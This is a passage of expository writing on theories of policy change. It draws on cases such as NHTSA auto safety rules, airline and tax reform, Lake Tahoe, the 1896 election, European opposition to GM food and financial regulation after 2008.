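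Courts were a large part of the reason. Companies could challenge a standard before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Mashaw and Harfst explain in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable. But the agency wanted to require some technologies because few cars had them yet. Judges were much more willing to uphold recalls. NHTSA could win by showing that an important part had failed more than a trivial number of times, even if it could not explain the failures or point to a single crash.

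Drivers also rebelled against the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until people buckled up. A 1972 court ruling had left the interlock in place while striking down most of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags. Drivers of 1974 models hated the device and sent Congress many complaints. Congress banned it that year, although supporters thought it might save ten thousand lives annually, and also banned belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same law strengthened recalls by giving owners free repairs and doubling the fines on companies.

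Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, while no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Recalls were probably a poor substitute for new safety standards. A survey NHTSA published in 2008 attributed only 2.4 per cent of crashes to vehicle failure, and repairing a defect seldom helps when the driver makes a mistake. However, Mashaw and Harfst cite an estimate by Bae and Benitez Silva that a recall reduces accidents involving the recalled model by about 10 per cent. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the evidence did not support claims that rulemaking had slowed and recalls had surged.

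Some of the measures to lock in the change worked. In 1981, the Reagan administration repealed a rule that required automatic belts or airbags. Insurers, who pay for injuries, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not adequately explained the repeal. Congress required airbags in 1991. An opinion article on Common Dreams (2021) credits a small group of advocates, including an organization funded by insurers, with keeping pressure on NHTSA through lawsuits and lobbying. It also complains that the agency's administrators retired to lucrative jobs in the industry.

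John Dingell of Michigan blocked bills for tougher standards in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. When NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, so they had little reason to sue. Mashaw and Harfst describe this as adaptation rather than failure. NHTSA survived, but it largely stopped doing what Congress had created it to do.

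### Airlines and taxes

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik follows several American reforms after Congress passed them and asks why some lasted. He argues that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the institutions behind the old policy and gives companies and other groups reason to invest in the new one.

Airline deregulation abolished the agency that had protected established airlines and gave many airlines a stake in competition. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A 1978 law phased out these controls and closed the board at the end of 1984. An airline that wanted its old protection back would have had to persuade Congress to create another agency, much as nuclear companies could no longer turn to the Atomic Energy Commission. Meanwhile, airlines spent heavily on hub airports and reservation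 systems designed for competition. Newer carriers depended on the freedom to enter routes, and some older ones that might have asked for protection, such as Pan Am, went bankrupt.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 traded lower tax rates for fewer special deductions. The top rate on personal income fell from 50 to 28 per cent. But the same congressional committees could still hand out tax breaks, and groups that had lost one could ask for another. Most taxpayers had only a small stake in a simpler tax code, and nobody had invested in it the way the airlines had invested in hubs.

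Congress then raised the top rate to 31 per cent in 1990 and 39.6 per cent in 1993. A $1,000 deduction that had saved a top-rate taxpayer $280 now saved $396, so lobbyists had more to gain by asking for one. Congress added new breaks through the 1990s without voting to repeal the reform. Some of its provisions lasted, including restrictions on tax shelters.

The two cases fit Patashnik's argument well, but they also differ because Congress can leave airfares alone for decades, while it has to keep revisiting taxes because the government always needs money.

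### When a reform creates its own opponents

In his later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that a policy is more likely to provoke a backlash when it imposes losses, goes too far or threatens arrangements people are strongly attached to. The ignition interlock met all three conditions, and drivers encountered it every time they got into the car.

In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare to cover very large medical bills and charged older people for the added protection, with the better-off paying most. Many of them were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. Backlash doesn't always succeed, however. Republicans campaigned for years against the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law. By the time they tried to repeal it in 2017, millions of people had gained insurance under it, and the attempt failed in the Senate by one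 vote.

### When a change is likely to last

*Policy Continuity and Change* (1984) argues that a policy's survival depends on how much its beneficiaries gain compared with what the people who pay for it lose. The cases suggest that organisation matters too, since insurers defended airbags better than taxpayers defended a simple tax code. The conditions below come from a handful of American cases whose endings were already known, so they are untested hypotheses.

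| A change is more likely to last if | Example | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| An organised group keeps gaining from it | Insurers gained from airbags | Only the regulated companies still comment on proposals |
| Opponents would have to build a new institution to undo it | Airlines had no board to return to | An old committee grants exemptions one at a time |
| Companies have made investments that depend on it | Airlines built hubs | Companies put off complying because they expect repeal |
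| The agency can defend its main power in court | NHTSA could not defend many of its standards | Officials turn to voluntary agreements or a secondary power |
| Its costs do not anger many people at once | The interlock angered drivers | Legislators of both parties repeat the same complaints |

An agency's budget and the amount of work it does are poor guides to whether a reform is holding. NHTSA recalled more and more vehicles in the years when it had nearly stopped issuing major standards. A better test is whether companies do anything they would not have done without the agency.

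## Is public attention the cause, or do rival coalitions drive change?

The groups that defend a reform after the public loses interest were often fighting for it before the public noticed. Insurers and safety advocates, for example, argued with carmakers about airbags for some twenty years. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith first published a theory of such long-running alliances, the advocacy coalition framework, in 1988. It is the main rival to Baumgartner and Jones's theory because it treats public attention as only one of several things that can shift the balance of power between existing coalitions.

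### What holds a coalition together

An advocacy coalition is a set of people from several institutions who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate their efforts over years. Its members may include legislators, agency officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and even judges. Sabatier and Weible, in *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), expect two to five coalitions in a subsystem, usually with one dominant. Heclo had seen only loose issue networks in similarly crowded policy areas.

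Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sort beliefs into three tiers:

- Deep core beliefs are about basic values, such as how much to trust markets or government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and hardly ever change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole subsystem, such as whether to develop or preserve the land around a lake. They are also very hard to change.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as whether to ban building on steep slopes where the soil washes away. New evidence can change these more easily.

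The tiers do not always match. Some American conservatives who generally prefer markets accept considerable regulation of water pollution, because they recognise that a factory upstream does not pay for the damage it does downstream.

People who agree still have a reason to leave the work to others, as Olson pointed out about consumers. Sabatier and Weible reply that shared beliefs make cooperation easier, and that allies can cooperate just by watching what each other does and adjusting their own plans. Weible tested part of this in California by asking people in a dispute over marine protected areas whom they tried to coordinate with. They tended to name people who shared their policy core beliefs, as the theory predicts. But commercial and recreational fishers, who both opposed the protected areas, disagreed about what was causing the problem and formed separate groups within their coalition.

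The fishers also stood to lose access to the water, so it is hard to separate their beliefs from their interests. An early study of offshore oil that Jenkins-Smith co-wrote found that self-interest mattered more to economic groups than to ideological ones. Daniel Nohrstedt later found politicians giving up some of their core beliefs for party unity and votes.

### Why the fights last so long

People tend to believe information that fits what they already think, and they remember defeats better than victories. An activist who has won three lawsuits and lost one may dwell on the loss. Sabatier and his colleagues call the result the devil shift, in which each side sees its opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. This draws allies closer and discourages them from talking to the other side, so nobody corrects the mistake.

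Policy core beliefs change so slowly that Sabatier advised researchers to follow a subsystem for ten years or more. According to Wellstead's *Plus ça Change, Plus C'est La Même Chose* (2017), one of the nine hypotheses in Sabatier's 1988 paper was that allies and opponents in a major dispute stay much the same for about a decade. Another was that the core of a government programme is unlikely to change without a significant disturbance from outside the subsystem.

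### Four paths to major change

An external shock starts outside the subsystem, as when a recession begins or a new party takes office. The Iranian revolution of 1979 affected American policy on car pollution by disrupting oil supplies and helping to elect Ronald Reagan, which gave one side of the dispute new opportunities.

An internal shock is a failure within the policy area, such as the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California. It can damage the dominant coalition more directly than an external shock because it casts doubt on the coalition's beliefs. A recession, which is an external shock, might make supporters of strict pollution rules worry about the cost, but it would not show that they were wrong about pollution.

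Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in what people think or intend to do about a policy, based on experience or new information. It usually affects secondary beliefs and may take more than ten years. Sabatier thought rivals would learn from each other most readily when the conflict was moderate, they agreed on measurements, and they met in a forum that experts respected.

A negotiated agreement becomes possible after a "hurting stalemate", when every side finds the present situation unacceptable. Sabatier and Weible took much of their advice on negotiation from the literature on mediation. They recommend a neutral chair, money from more than one coalition and at least half a dozen meetings over a year or so, attended by the same people, because trust forms between individuals. All the important groups should take part and have a veto, since anyone left out may challenge the agreement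 elsewhere. Part of the dispute must also be about facts, so they would not expect talks to settle abortion, for example.

A higher level of government can also impose a change, as Congress does when it preempts state law. Later work treats this as a fifth path.

### A settlement at Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, is famous for its clear water. Soil and nutrients wash off roads and building sites and feed algae, which cloud the water. In the 1960s, many people in the area vaguely wanted to protect the lake, but by the mid-1980s they had split into distinct camps. Conservationists wanted to stop most new building, while landowners and many local businesses wanted to allow more.

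In 1984, the regional planning agency adopted a plan that would have let some building resume after a long moratorium. The state of California and a conservation group sued, and a federal judge blocked the plan. This left landowners unable to build, and conservationists were also dissatisfied because existing roads and houses continued to send dirt into the lake. The two sides negotiated, and in 1987 the agency adopted a new plan. It protected the most fragile land and scored vacant lots by how suitable they were for building, so that owners of the best lots could build first.

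The agreement fits the belief tiers well. The scoring turned much of the dispute into a question about soil and slopes, so nobody had to give up a view about whether the basin needed more houses. In *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, Weible and Sabatier (2009) treat a 1984 survey of participants as showing an adversarial subsystem and a 2001 survey as showing a collaborative one.

However, Lake Tahoe isn't an independent test of the negotiation path, because Sabatier and Weible cite it as one of the cases that led them to add the path. Until then, their theory had said that major change needed a shock. Other explanations are also possible. Kauneckis and Imperial (2007), in *Collaborative watershed governance in Lake Tahoe*, focus on how the institutions for managing conflict around the lake changed over time.

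Baumgartner and Jones's theory could also explain part of what happened. After losing at the planning agency, the conservationists took the issue to a court, which is venue shopping. Without the judge's order, the landowners would have had little reason to negotiate.

### The two theories compared

| Question | Baumgartner and Jones | Advocacy coalition framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Newcomers from other committees, agencies and courts, alongside the critics who recruit them | Coalitions that have fought over the policy for years |
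| What does the public do? | Its attention helps take the issue away from the specialists | Its support is a resource, like money, information, legal authority, volunteers and good leaders |
| Why does major change come? | A new image and a new venue reinforce each other | A shock, learning or an agreement changes beliefs or the balance of power |
| How fast? | In a burst, after years of small changes | Quickly after some shocks, but over a decade or more through learning |
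| What would count against it? | Many major changes on issues that never left the specialists | Major changes that follow none of the paths, or people who often switch sides |

The theories disagree most clearly about major changes that happen while the public, the press and party leaders are paying little attention. Baumgartner and colleagues hold that major change first needs a place on the national agenda, so such changes should be very rare. Sabatier and Weible would expect some of them, because rivals can learn from each other or reach an agreement in private. The British finding that about half of large changes in lawmaking were procedural or drew almost no public attention favours the coalition theory on this point. It would be stronger evidence if it separated the procedural changes from those that drew little attention.

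The Calvert Cliffs ruling on nuclear plants, the opposite case, is harder to use as a test because both explanations fit it. Baumgartner and Jones would call the ruling a change of venue, while Sabatier would call it an external event, since a law from one subsystem had upset another.

### How often researchers found each path

*There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 161 applications of the framework published between 2007 and 2014. The studies had more than 130 first authors from 25 countries, and most concerned policy debates outside the United States. A follow-up, *Policy Change* (2017), examined the 67 articles that dealt with policy change. Knowt's study notes on the follow-up, also titled *Policy Change*, list how often researchers identified each path to change across 131 policy changes.

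| Path | Changes in which researchers found it | Changes in which it was the only path |
|---|---|---|
| External events | 78 (60%) | 20 |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 13 |
| Imposed by a higher authority | 20 (15%) | 2 |
| Internal events | 13 (10%) | 1 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because 71 of the changes followed more than one path. Eight followed no path that the researchers identified. External events were present in 18 of the 28 changes that the researchers called major. The other ten had none, which is a lot given that major change without an external event was unlikely under the original theory.

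Negotiation was fairly common, but researchers identified a hurting stalemate in only 12 of the 41 negotiated changes. Either rivals often negotiate without one, or researchers often did not look for one.

These counts can't show how much the paths matter, because the articles covered 131 changes but only 17 cases in which policy stayed the same. If external events are just as common when policy stays the same, finding them in 60 per cent of changes is not evidence that they cause change. Researchers also classified the change as major or minor in only 48 of the 131 cases, although the theory makes different predictions for each type.

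The counts also don't show whether public attention is the cause. The reviewers left out heightened attention and changes in the government's agenda because they assumed that both accompany policy change, but the two theories disagree about whether they do.

Scholars have continued to apply the framework. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) reviews it for research on the shift to more sustainable technologies, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven case studies from around the world. But more cases will add little if researchers choose them in the same way. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues, including Weible, acknowledge in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* that most studies of policy change under the framework describe a single case and confirm one or more of the paths.

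### Theories that fit too much

In 1988, Sabatier made a fairly risky prediction about external shocks. He and his colleagues have since added internal shocks, negotiated agreements and orders from above as paths to change, and almost any change will follow at least one of these paths. They also call the paths necessary but not sufficient, so a shock that changes nothing doesn't count against the theory either. *Policy Stalemate and Policy Change in Israel's Water Sector 1970–2010* argues that the theory leaves out the story people tell in public about a shock, which helps determine whether policy changes. Including it would bring the theory closer to Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a policy image.

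Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, goes further and calls most of the framework's hypotheses relatively trivial, with little evidence to confirm them. Sabatier and Weible defend their revisions as a normal part of science, as long as the basic principles stay the same. That is reasonable, but each revision needs testing on cases that did not inspire it. Wellstead reports that an earlier review of 80 applications found that most did not test the formal hypotheses, and that people changed coalitions more often than one would expect if alliances were as stable as Sabatier had proposed.

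Baumgartner and Jones have a similar problem, because scholars usually identify bursts after they happen and, as the dispute over tobacco showed, without a fixed rule. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, describe a burst in British climate policy that lasted at least four years, from 2006 to 2010. In March 2006, the government expected the new measures in its programme to cut emissions by 2 to 3 million tonnes a year. In July 2009, it expected its latest plan to cut them by more than 9 million tonnes a year, and by then a 2008 law required Britain to cut emissions by at least 80 per cent from their 1990 level by 2050.

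Carter and Jacobs found the new image and the changes of venue that Baumgartner and Jones would expect. But the period they studied lasted longer than the bursts in most studies, which they note are no more than a year. They attribute the difference partly to competition between the main parties, each of which wanted to look serious about the climate. Neither American theory gives parties much of a role.

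### When each theory is more useful

Public attention and coalitions are often parts of the same process, because coalitions work to attract attention. Daniel Ford and the Union of Concerned Scientists were trying to publicise reactor safety before most reporters took an interest. Baumgartner and Jones better explain how such critics get a hearing outside the original policy community, while Sabatier better explains why they keep going for years without being heard and why they have a proposal ready when a shock comes.

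The theories differ on whether major change requires public attention, and the evidence suggests that it does not always. Coalitions may still need outsiders, however. At Lake Tahoe, an agreement reached with little public attention depended on an earlier appeal to a judge.

The two explanations also lead to conflicting advice for campaigners about venues. A group that keeps losing wants many places to appeal, but Sabatier and Weible expect negotiations to succeed more often when the parties have few attractive alternatives to an agreement. A group may therefore need another venue to force its opponents to negotiate, and then have to persuade its own members to stop using that venue.

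## What happens to a narrow issue when a mass audience takes it up?

A group that takes its dispute to a larger audience can lose control of what the dispute is about. The newcomers already have parties, loyalties and quarrels, which they may care about much more than the original question. Schattschneider called this the displacement of conflicts, in which a stronger dispute replaces a weaker one or redraws its sides.

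### Unequal disputes

The sociologist E. A. Ross argued that a society with many overlapping disputes is less likely to tear itself apart, because people who oppose each other in one dispute are allies in another. In his 1957 address, Schattschneider replied that this assumes people care about every dispute equally. When they don't, he said, "What they want more becomes the enemy of what they want less." For example, if two neighbours both want a cleaner river but support opposite sides in a civil war, they probably won't campaign for the river together.

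He therefore thought that a bigger, unrelated dispute was more dangerous to a cause than its direct opponents were, and he compared such a dispute to an attack on an army's flank. Campaigners against a pesticide can prepare for the manufacturer's arguments, but they can do much less if a war breaks out or if half the country comes to hate their best-known supporter for some other reason.

Whoever defines the alternatives in a dispute also determines who is on each side. For example, if a government proposes a dam and people argue about whether the valley needs electricity, factory owners and householders may side against fishermen. If they argue instead about whether the government should own power stations, private electricity companies may join the fishermen in opposing the dam. A different side may then have the majority, even though the dam and the people are the same.

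Displacing one conflict with another is useful to people who are losing. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, Schattschneider warned that a defeated minority that goes on fighting the same battle may isolate itself permanently. The majority has good reason to keep the old battle going, since a new one may divide it. He thought a new dispute was more likely to take over if it was intense and visible, if it divided people in much the same way as other existing disputes, and if many people were unhappy with the existing sides. He gave no way to measure these conditions in advance.

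### The election of 1896

One of Schattschneider's main examples came from the 1890s, when many farmers in the South and West faced low crop prices and heavy debts. Some joined the People's Party, or Populists, which wanted public ownership of the railways, an income tax that took more from the rich, and more money in circulation. If poor farmers in both regions had voted together, they would have threatened the conservatives who ran the Democratic Party in the South and the Republican Party in the North.

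In Schattschneider's account, conservatives defeated the Populists by reviving the old hostility between the regions, which separated the movement's western and southern branches. This meant they didn't have to win an argument about railways or debt. Conservative Democrats kept their monopoly in the South, where they also used racial hostility to keep poor whites on their side, and the right wing of the Republican Party came to dominate the North and West. The result was one-party politics in much of the country. According to Wikisum, Schattschneider thought one-party politics tended to give political power to people who already had economic power.

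The Populists' own programme had also shrunk by the 1896 election. The Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan, who campaigned for "free silver", the unlimited coinage of silver. This would have raised prices, which suited farmers in debt but gave factory workers reason to worry about the cost of food. The Populists endorsed Bryan too. Tom Watson, a Populist leader who had wanted a separate and more radical programme, complained that the Democrats had cast the Populists as "Jonah while they play whale", according to Macmillan's *New National Realities*.

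The Republican candidate, William McKinley, won. Macmillan's *The Election of 1896* describes his coalition as big business and urban industrial workers in the Northeast and Midwest. The Democrats were strong only in the South and in small towns and rural areas in the Great Plains and Mountain states. This only partly fits Schattschneider's account, because much of the rural West was on the same side as the South.

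The timing is also doubtful. The Populists had already suffered losses in 1894 from which they never recovered. *The 1896 Realignment*, which re-examines presidential and House election results, finds that voters changed sides gradually and mostly after 1896. According to Campbell, the political scientist David Mayhew disputes every supposed realignment of American parties except that of 1932. These objections apply mainly to the idea that a single election rearranged the parties. A regional division could still have weakened the farmers' movement over many years, but a slower change is harder to credit to anyone's strategy.

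### An invented example of partisan sorting

In the United States today, the dispute between the two parties is the one most likely to take over a narrow issue. Partisan sorting happens when people who had mixed views on an issue move to their party's side.

Suppose that 60 of 100 voters support a new safety rule, including 36 of the 48 in party X and 24 of the 52 in party Y. The issue then becomes widely known, and X's leaders come out for the rule while Y's leaders come out against it. The table uses these made-up numbers to show what happens if some of the voters who disagree with their party switch to its position.

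| Share of those at odds with their party who follow it | Supporters in party X | Supporters in party Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Half | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| All | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The rule loses support because it had more supporters in Y than opponents in X. When half of the voters who disagree with their party adopt its position, the rule gains six voters in X and loses twelve in Y. This can happen without anyone learning anything new about the rule. Once everyone follows their party, support for the rule equals the size of the party that backs it. If Y's leaders had backed the rule and X's had opposed it, support would have ended at 52.

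A majority of voters still supports the rule as long as fewer than five in six of those who disagree with their party adopt its position. But if these 100 people were senators, losing just one of the original 60 supporters could stop the rule, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate before they can pass the Senate.

### What presidents do to an issue

Frances Lee's *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) found this kind of sorting among politicians. She studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and argued that a president who takes up an issue gives both parties a stake in whether he succeeds. Members of his own party tend to benefit from his success, while members of the other party gain little and may suffer from it, so they have a reason to oppose a bill they might have supported if someone less prominent had proposed it.

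The parties were further apart on the president's agenda even when Lee controlled for what each vote was about and analysed votes on ideologically divisive issues separately. She did this to test whether presidents simply choose issues that already divide the parties. Her controls may not capture everything, since a president's education bill could be more ambitious than other education bills. Even so, the finding is a problem for campaigners, because Baumgartner and Jones's theory treats attention from the president and the whole of Congress as a precondition for major change.

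The parties have voted against each other even more often since then. Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in 85.3 per cent of roll-call votes in 2025, breaking the record of 74.6 per cent set in 2023. Party leaders have a lot of say over what comes to a vote, so these figures don't mean that the parties disagree about 85 per cent of what government does.

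A divided Congress rarely passes major laws with only one party's votes. Lee and James Curry identified 254 policy priorities of congressional majority parties over thirty years. According to the University of Maryland's *Majority party rules maybe not*, the parties clearly achieved only ten of these, or 4 per cent, without support from the minority party and its top leaders. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was a rare major law that passed on a party-line vote. When one party adopts an issue as its own, politicians may therefore give many speeches about it without passing a law.

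### Climate change and party cues

Ordinary voters can divide along party lines even on a question of science. Before the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, Republicans and Democrats differed little in their beliefs about climate change. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay on research by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula.

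Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with party cues from politicians, especially Democrats. Party cues are signals of where a party stands, such as a senator's statement on the evening news. They studied these cues rather than the common explanation that fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks misled the public. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to track cues in news stories over the same years.

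Democrats supplied most of the cues. At times they appeared in more than half of news stories on climate change, and from the 1990s on, at least 90 per cent of their messages supported climate science or action. Republicans appeared less and less often after 2001, eventually in under 10 per cent of coverage. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20 per cent of their messages cast doubt on the science. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, released his climate documentary in 2006 and appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate change stories in 2007.

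On this view, Republican voters were partly reacting against Democrats rather than following their own leaders. News coverage offers less support for the industry explanation than many people assume. The Breakthrough Institute reports that people who denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of articles on it between 1984 and 2014. But it accepts that the industry's campaign may have had an important influence on Republican politicians, who can block a law whatever voters think.

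The polls and news stories can't show what caused what. For instance, a bill that threatened to raise fuel prices might have led Democrats to talk more about the climate and Republicans to doubt the science. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more sceptical views. This is better evidence of cause, but the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the views they reported may not last.

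Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on evolution as well as on climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but made no difference to their views on evolution. So people may doubt a scientific finding without politicians prompting them, but conservatives' doubts about climate change seem to depend heavily on political debate.

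### Genetically modified food in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) food became a mass issue in Europe without dividing voters neatly between the main parties. Under a 1990 European law, officials and their scientific advisers assessed whether each new GM crop would harm human health or the environment, and at first few others took much interest.

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The public therefore had little trust in official reassurances about food when the first American GM soya arrived by ship later that year. It was mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it.

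Environmental groups, consumer organisations and small farmers then widened the argument beyond safety. The American company Monsanto had designed the soya to survive Monsanto's own weedkiller, and it used patents to stop farmers from saving seed. People who knew nothing about toxicology could have an opinion about whether one company should have that much control over farming. Others objected to American pressure on Europe to accept the crops.

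José Bové, a French sheep farmer, combined several of these disputes. He had helped destroy GM maize seed in 1998. In August 1999 he and other farmers dismantled part of a McDonald's under construction in Millau. They were protesting against tariffs that the United States had imposed on Roquefort cheese because the EU refused to import hormone-treated beef. The restaurant had little to do with the safety of GM crops, but the protest made Bové famous, and he used his fame to campaign against the crops.

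The side that wanted restrictions gained a great deal. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and it adopted stricter labelling rules in 2003. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delays in approving crops had broken trade rules, but European farmers still grow very little GM food. The wider argument has been part of EU law since 2015, when governments gained the power to ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use.

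The victory is limited because Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya to feed animals, and the meat and milk from those animals need no GM label. The mad cow scandal might also have turned shoppers against GM food even if nobody had talked about patents or trade.

### When displacement helps

Opponents of GM food had two advantages that American climate campaigners lacked. Small farmers on the right and environmentalists on the left could both oppose the crops, so widening the dispute added supporters without driving away many existing ones. Opponents could also win by blocking approvals, whereas climate campaigners needed Congress to pass legislation.

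Partisan sorting is less risky for a cause with little support. Suppose only 30 of the 100 invented voters had backed the safety rule, 18 in party X and 12 in party Y. If X's leaders adopted the rule and everyone followed their party, support would rise to 48. That is too few to pass the rule, but 48 senators could easily block a bill to repeal an existing rule by keeping debate going. Displacement is therefore more likely to help a small minority, or people who want to block something, than a group with quiet majority support in both parties.

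Even the winners may not get what they first wanted. People who joined the European dispute to demand better safety tests got rules that let a government ban a crop even after it has passed the tests. The rules suited opponents of Monsanto but did not improve the tests.

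## Did the 2008 crisis open up financial regulation?

The European dispute over GM food drew in millions of people who knew nothing about toxicology. Financial regulation, by contrast, rarely interested anyone outside the profession until the 2008 crisis gave taxpayers an obvious reason to care.

### Who made the rules before 2008

In 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of large economies, created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its members are unelected officials from central banks and supervisory agencies. They cannot make law, but they agree on standards that regulators in each country turn into rules. The most important standards cover capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

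Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, a bank generally needed capital equal to 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by how risky they were. A 2004 revision let large banks estimate much of that risk with their own models. If a bank's model rated $100 billion of loans half as risky as before, the capital it needed could fall from $8 billion to $4 billion. An outsider who thought that was too little capital had to challenge a model that only the bank and its supervisors could see.

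Tsingou (2014), in *Club governance and the making of global financial rules*, calls the people behind such standards a club. She drew on more than 80 interviews from between 1998 and 2010 and studied the Group of Thirty, a private body with members from public office and private finance. In her account, members valued reputation and a record of serious policy work, and the club gave private firms a way to influence public rules.

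A similar circle handled emergencies in the United States. In September 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse. *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* (Woolley and Ziegler, 2011) describes how the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, called in the heads of a dozen large firms. Within days, and without any involvement from Congress, the firms had acquired 90 per cent of the fund.

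The policy image protecting this community was that markets corrected themselves and passed risk to whoever could best bear it. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, challenged that image in May 1998. She suggested regulating privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. The Treasury Secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and other regulators opposed her. Four months later, Long-Term Capital Management, which held huge positions in derivatives, nearly failed, but policymakers still did not listen to Born. In 2000, Congress barred federal agencies from regulating most of these contracts.

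Woolley and Ziegler point out that American regulators competed for jurisdiction, and that each kind of firm tended to defend its own regulator. But these disputes within the policy community were mostly about who should supervise whom, and few participants wanted much more supervision.

### The bailouts bring in an audience

In September 2008, officials called bankers to a weekend meeting at the New York Fed to arrange a rescue of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The bankers did not agree on one, Lehman went bankrupt and credit markets froze. Within weeks, Congress authorised $700 billion to prop up the financial system. By October 2009, about one American worker in ten was unemployed.

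The Obama administration was cautious at first. It wanted to calm the markets, and its June 2009 plan kept most of the existing regulators. In October, Goldman Sachs and other investment banks announced large bonuses, and White House polls showed that the public thought the president was too close to Wall Street. In December, Obama complained on television about "fat-cat bankers", and in January 2010 he backed a much tougher restriction on banks. In April, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Goldman of fraud, which further helped supporters of reform. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the broadest change to American financial regulation since the 1930s, on 21 July 2010.

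Public interest was still limited. Woolley and Ziegler found that financial reform drew consistently less attention than health care, and note that a *Time* review of the major events of 2010 omitted Dodd-Frank. They take this as strong evidence that people avoid subjects they consider technical, even after a disaster.

Many of the newcomers were businesses. Of the 788 organisations that registered to lobby on the bill, only 36 per cent came from mainstream finance. Caterpillar, IBM and Boeing, for instance, objected to new rules on derivatives before any committee had taken up the administration's plan. They used derivatives to protect themselves against price swings, and their objections suited the banks that sold them the contracts.

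Americans for Financial Reform (AFR) was a different kind of newcomer. Consumer groups, trade unions, civil-rights organisations and others formed it in 2009, and more than 250 groups eventually joined. Its yearly budget was about $1.5 million, tiny for a lobby of that size. Woolley and Ziegler call it the first cohesive voice from outside the industry in American financial politics.

### The consumer bureau

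The outsiders' greatest success was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had proposed something like it in her 2007 article "Unsafe at Any Rate". She observed that nobody could legally sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders could sell a mortgage with the same chance of the family losing its home. People who knew nothing about banking regulation could follow that argument.

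The administration included the proposal in its plan in June 2009. Kastner, in *Forging Legitimizing Coalitions*, reports that Treasury officials had consulted consumer groups several times while drafting the plan, and that a banking lobbyist told her the industry felt "cut out of the process". Lobbyists have some reason to exaggerate their weakness, but the outcome supports this lobbyist's account, since an industry group had openly said that it wanted to kill the Bureau and failed to do so.

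Congress gave the Bureau a single director and protected funding from the Federal Reserve, and allowed states to set stricter rules than the Bureau's but not weaker ones. Bankers got Congress to drop a requirement that lenders offer simple, standard products, and to leave enforcement for banks with assets of $10 billion or less to the older regulators. Car dealers who arranged loans were entirely exempt from the Bureau's supervision.

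*The Power of Weak Interests in Financial Reforms* (Kastner, 2016) attributes the Bureau's creation to a broad coalition of weak groups that found influential allies inside and outside Congress. It probably also helped that, as Woolley and Ziegler point out, the most powerful financial firms did not make their profits from lending to ordinary consumers. American campaigners failed to win a financial transaction tax, which would have hit trading itself, and Kastner's *Civil Society and Financial Regulation* (2018) compares that failure with the Bureau's creation.

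### What the specialists kept

The specialists kept control of policy on systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for it, made up mainly of the heads of existing agencies and chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Industry groups mostly supported the council because it left daily supervision with regulators they already knew. Some economists wanted to break up the biggest banks instead, but Congress soundly rejected amendments along those lines. The regulators and the Basel Committee continued to set capital standards.

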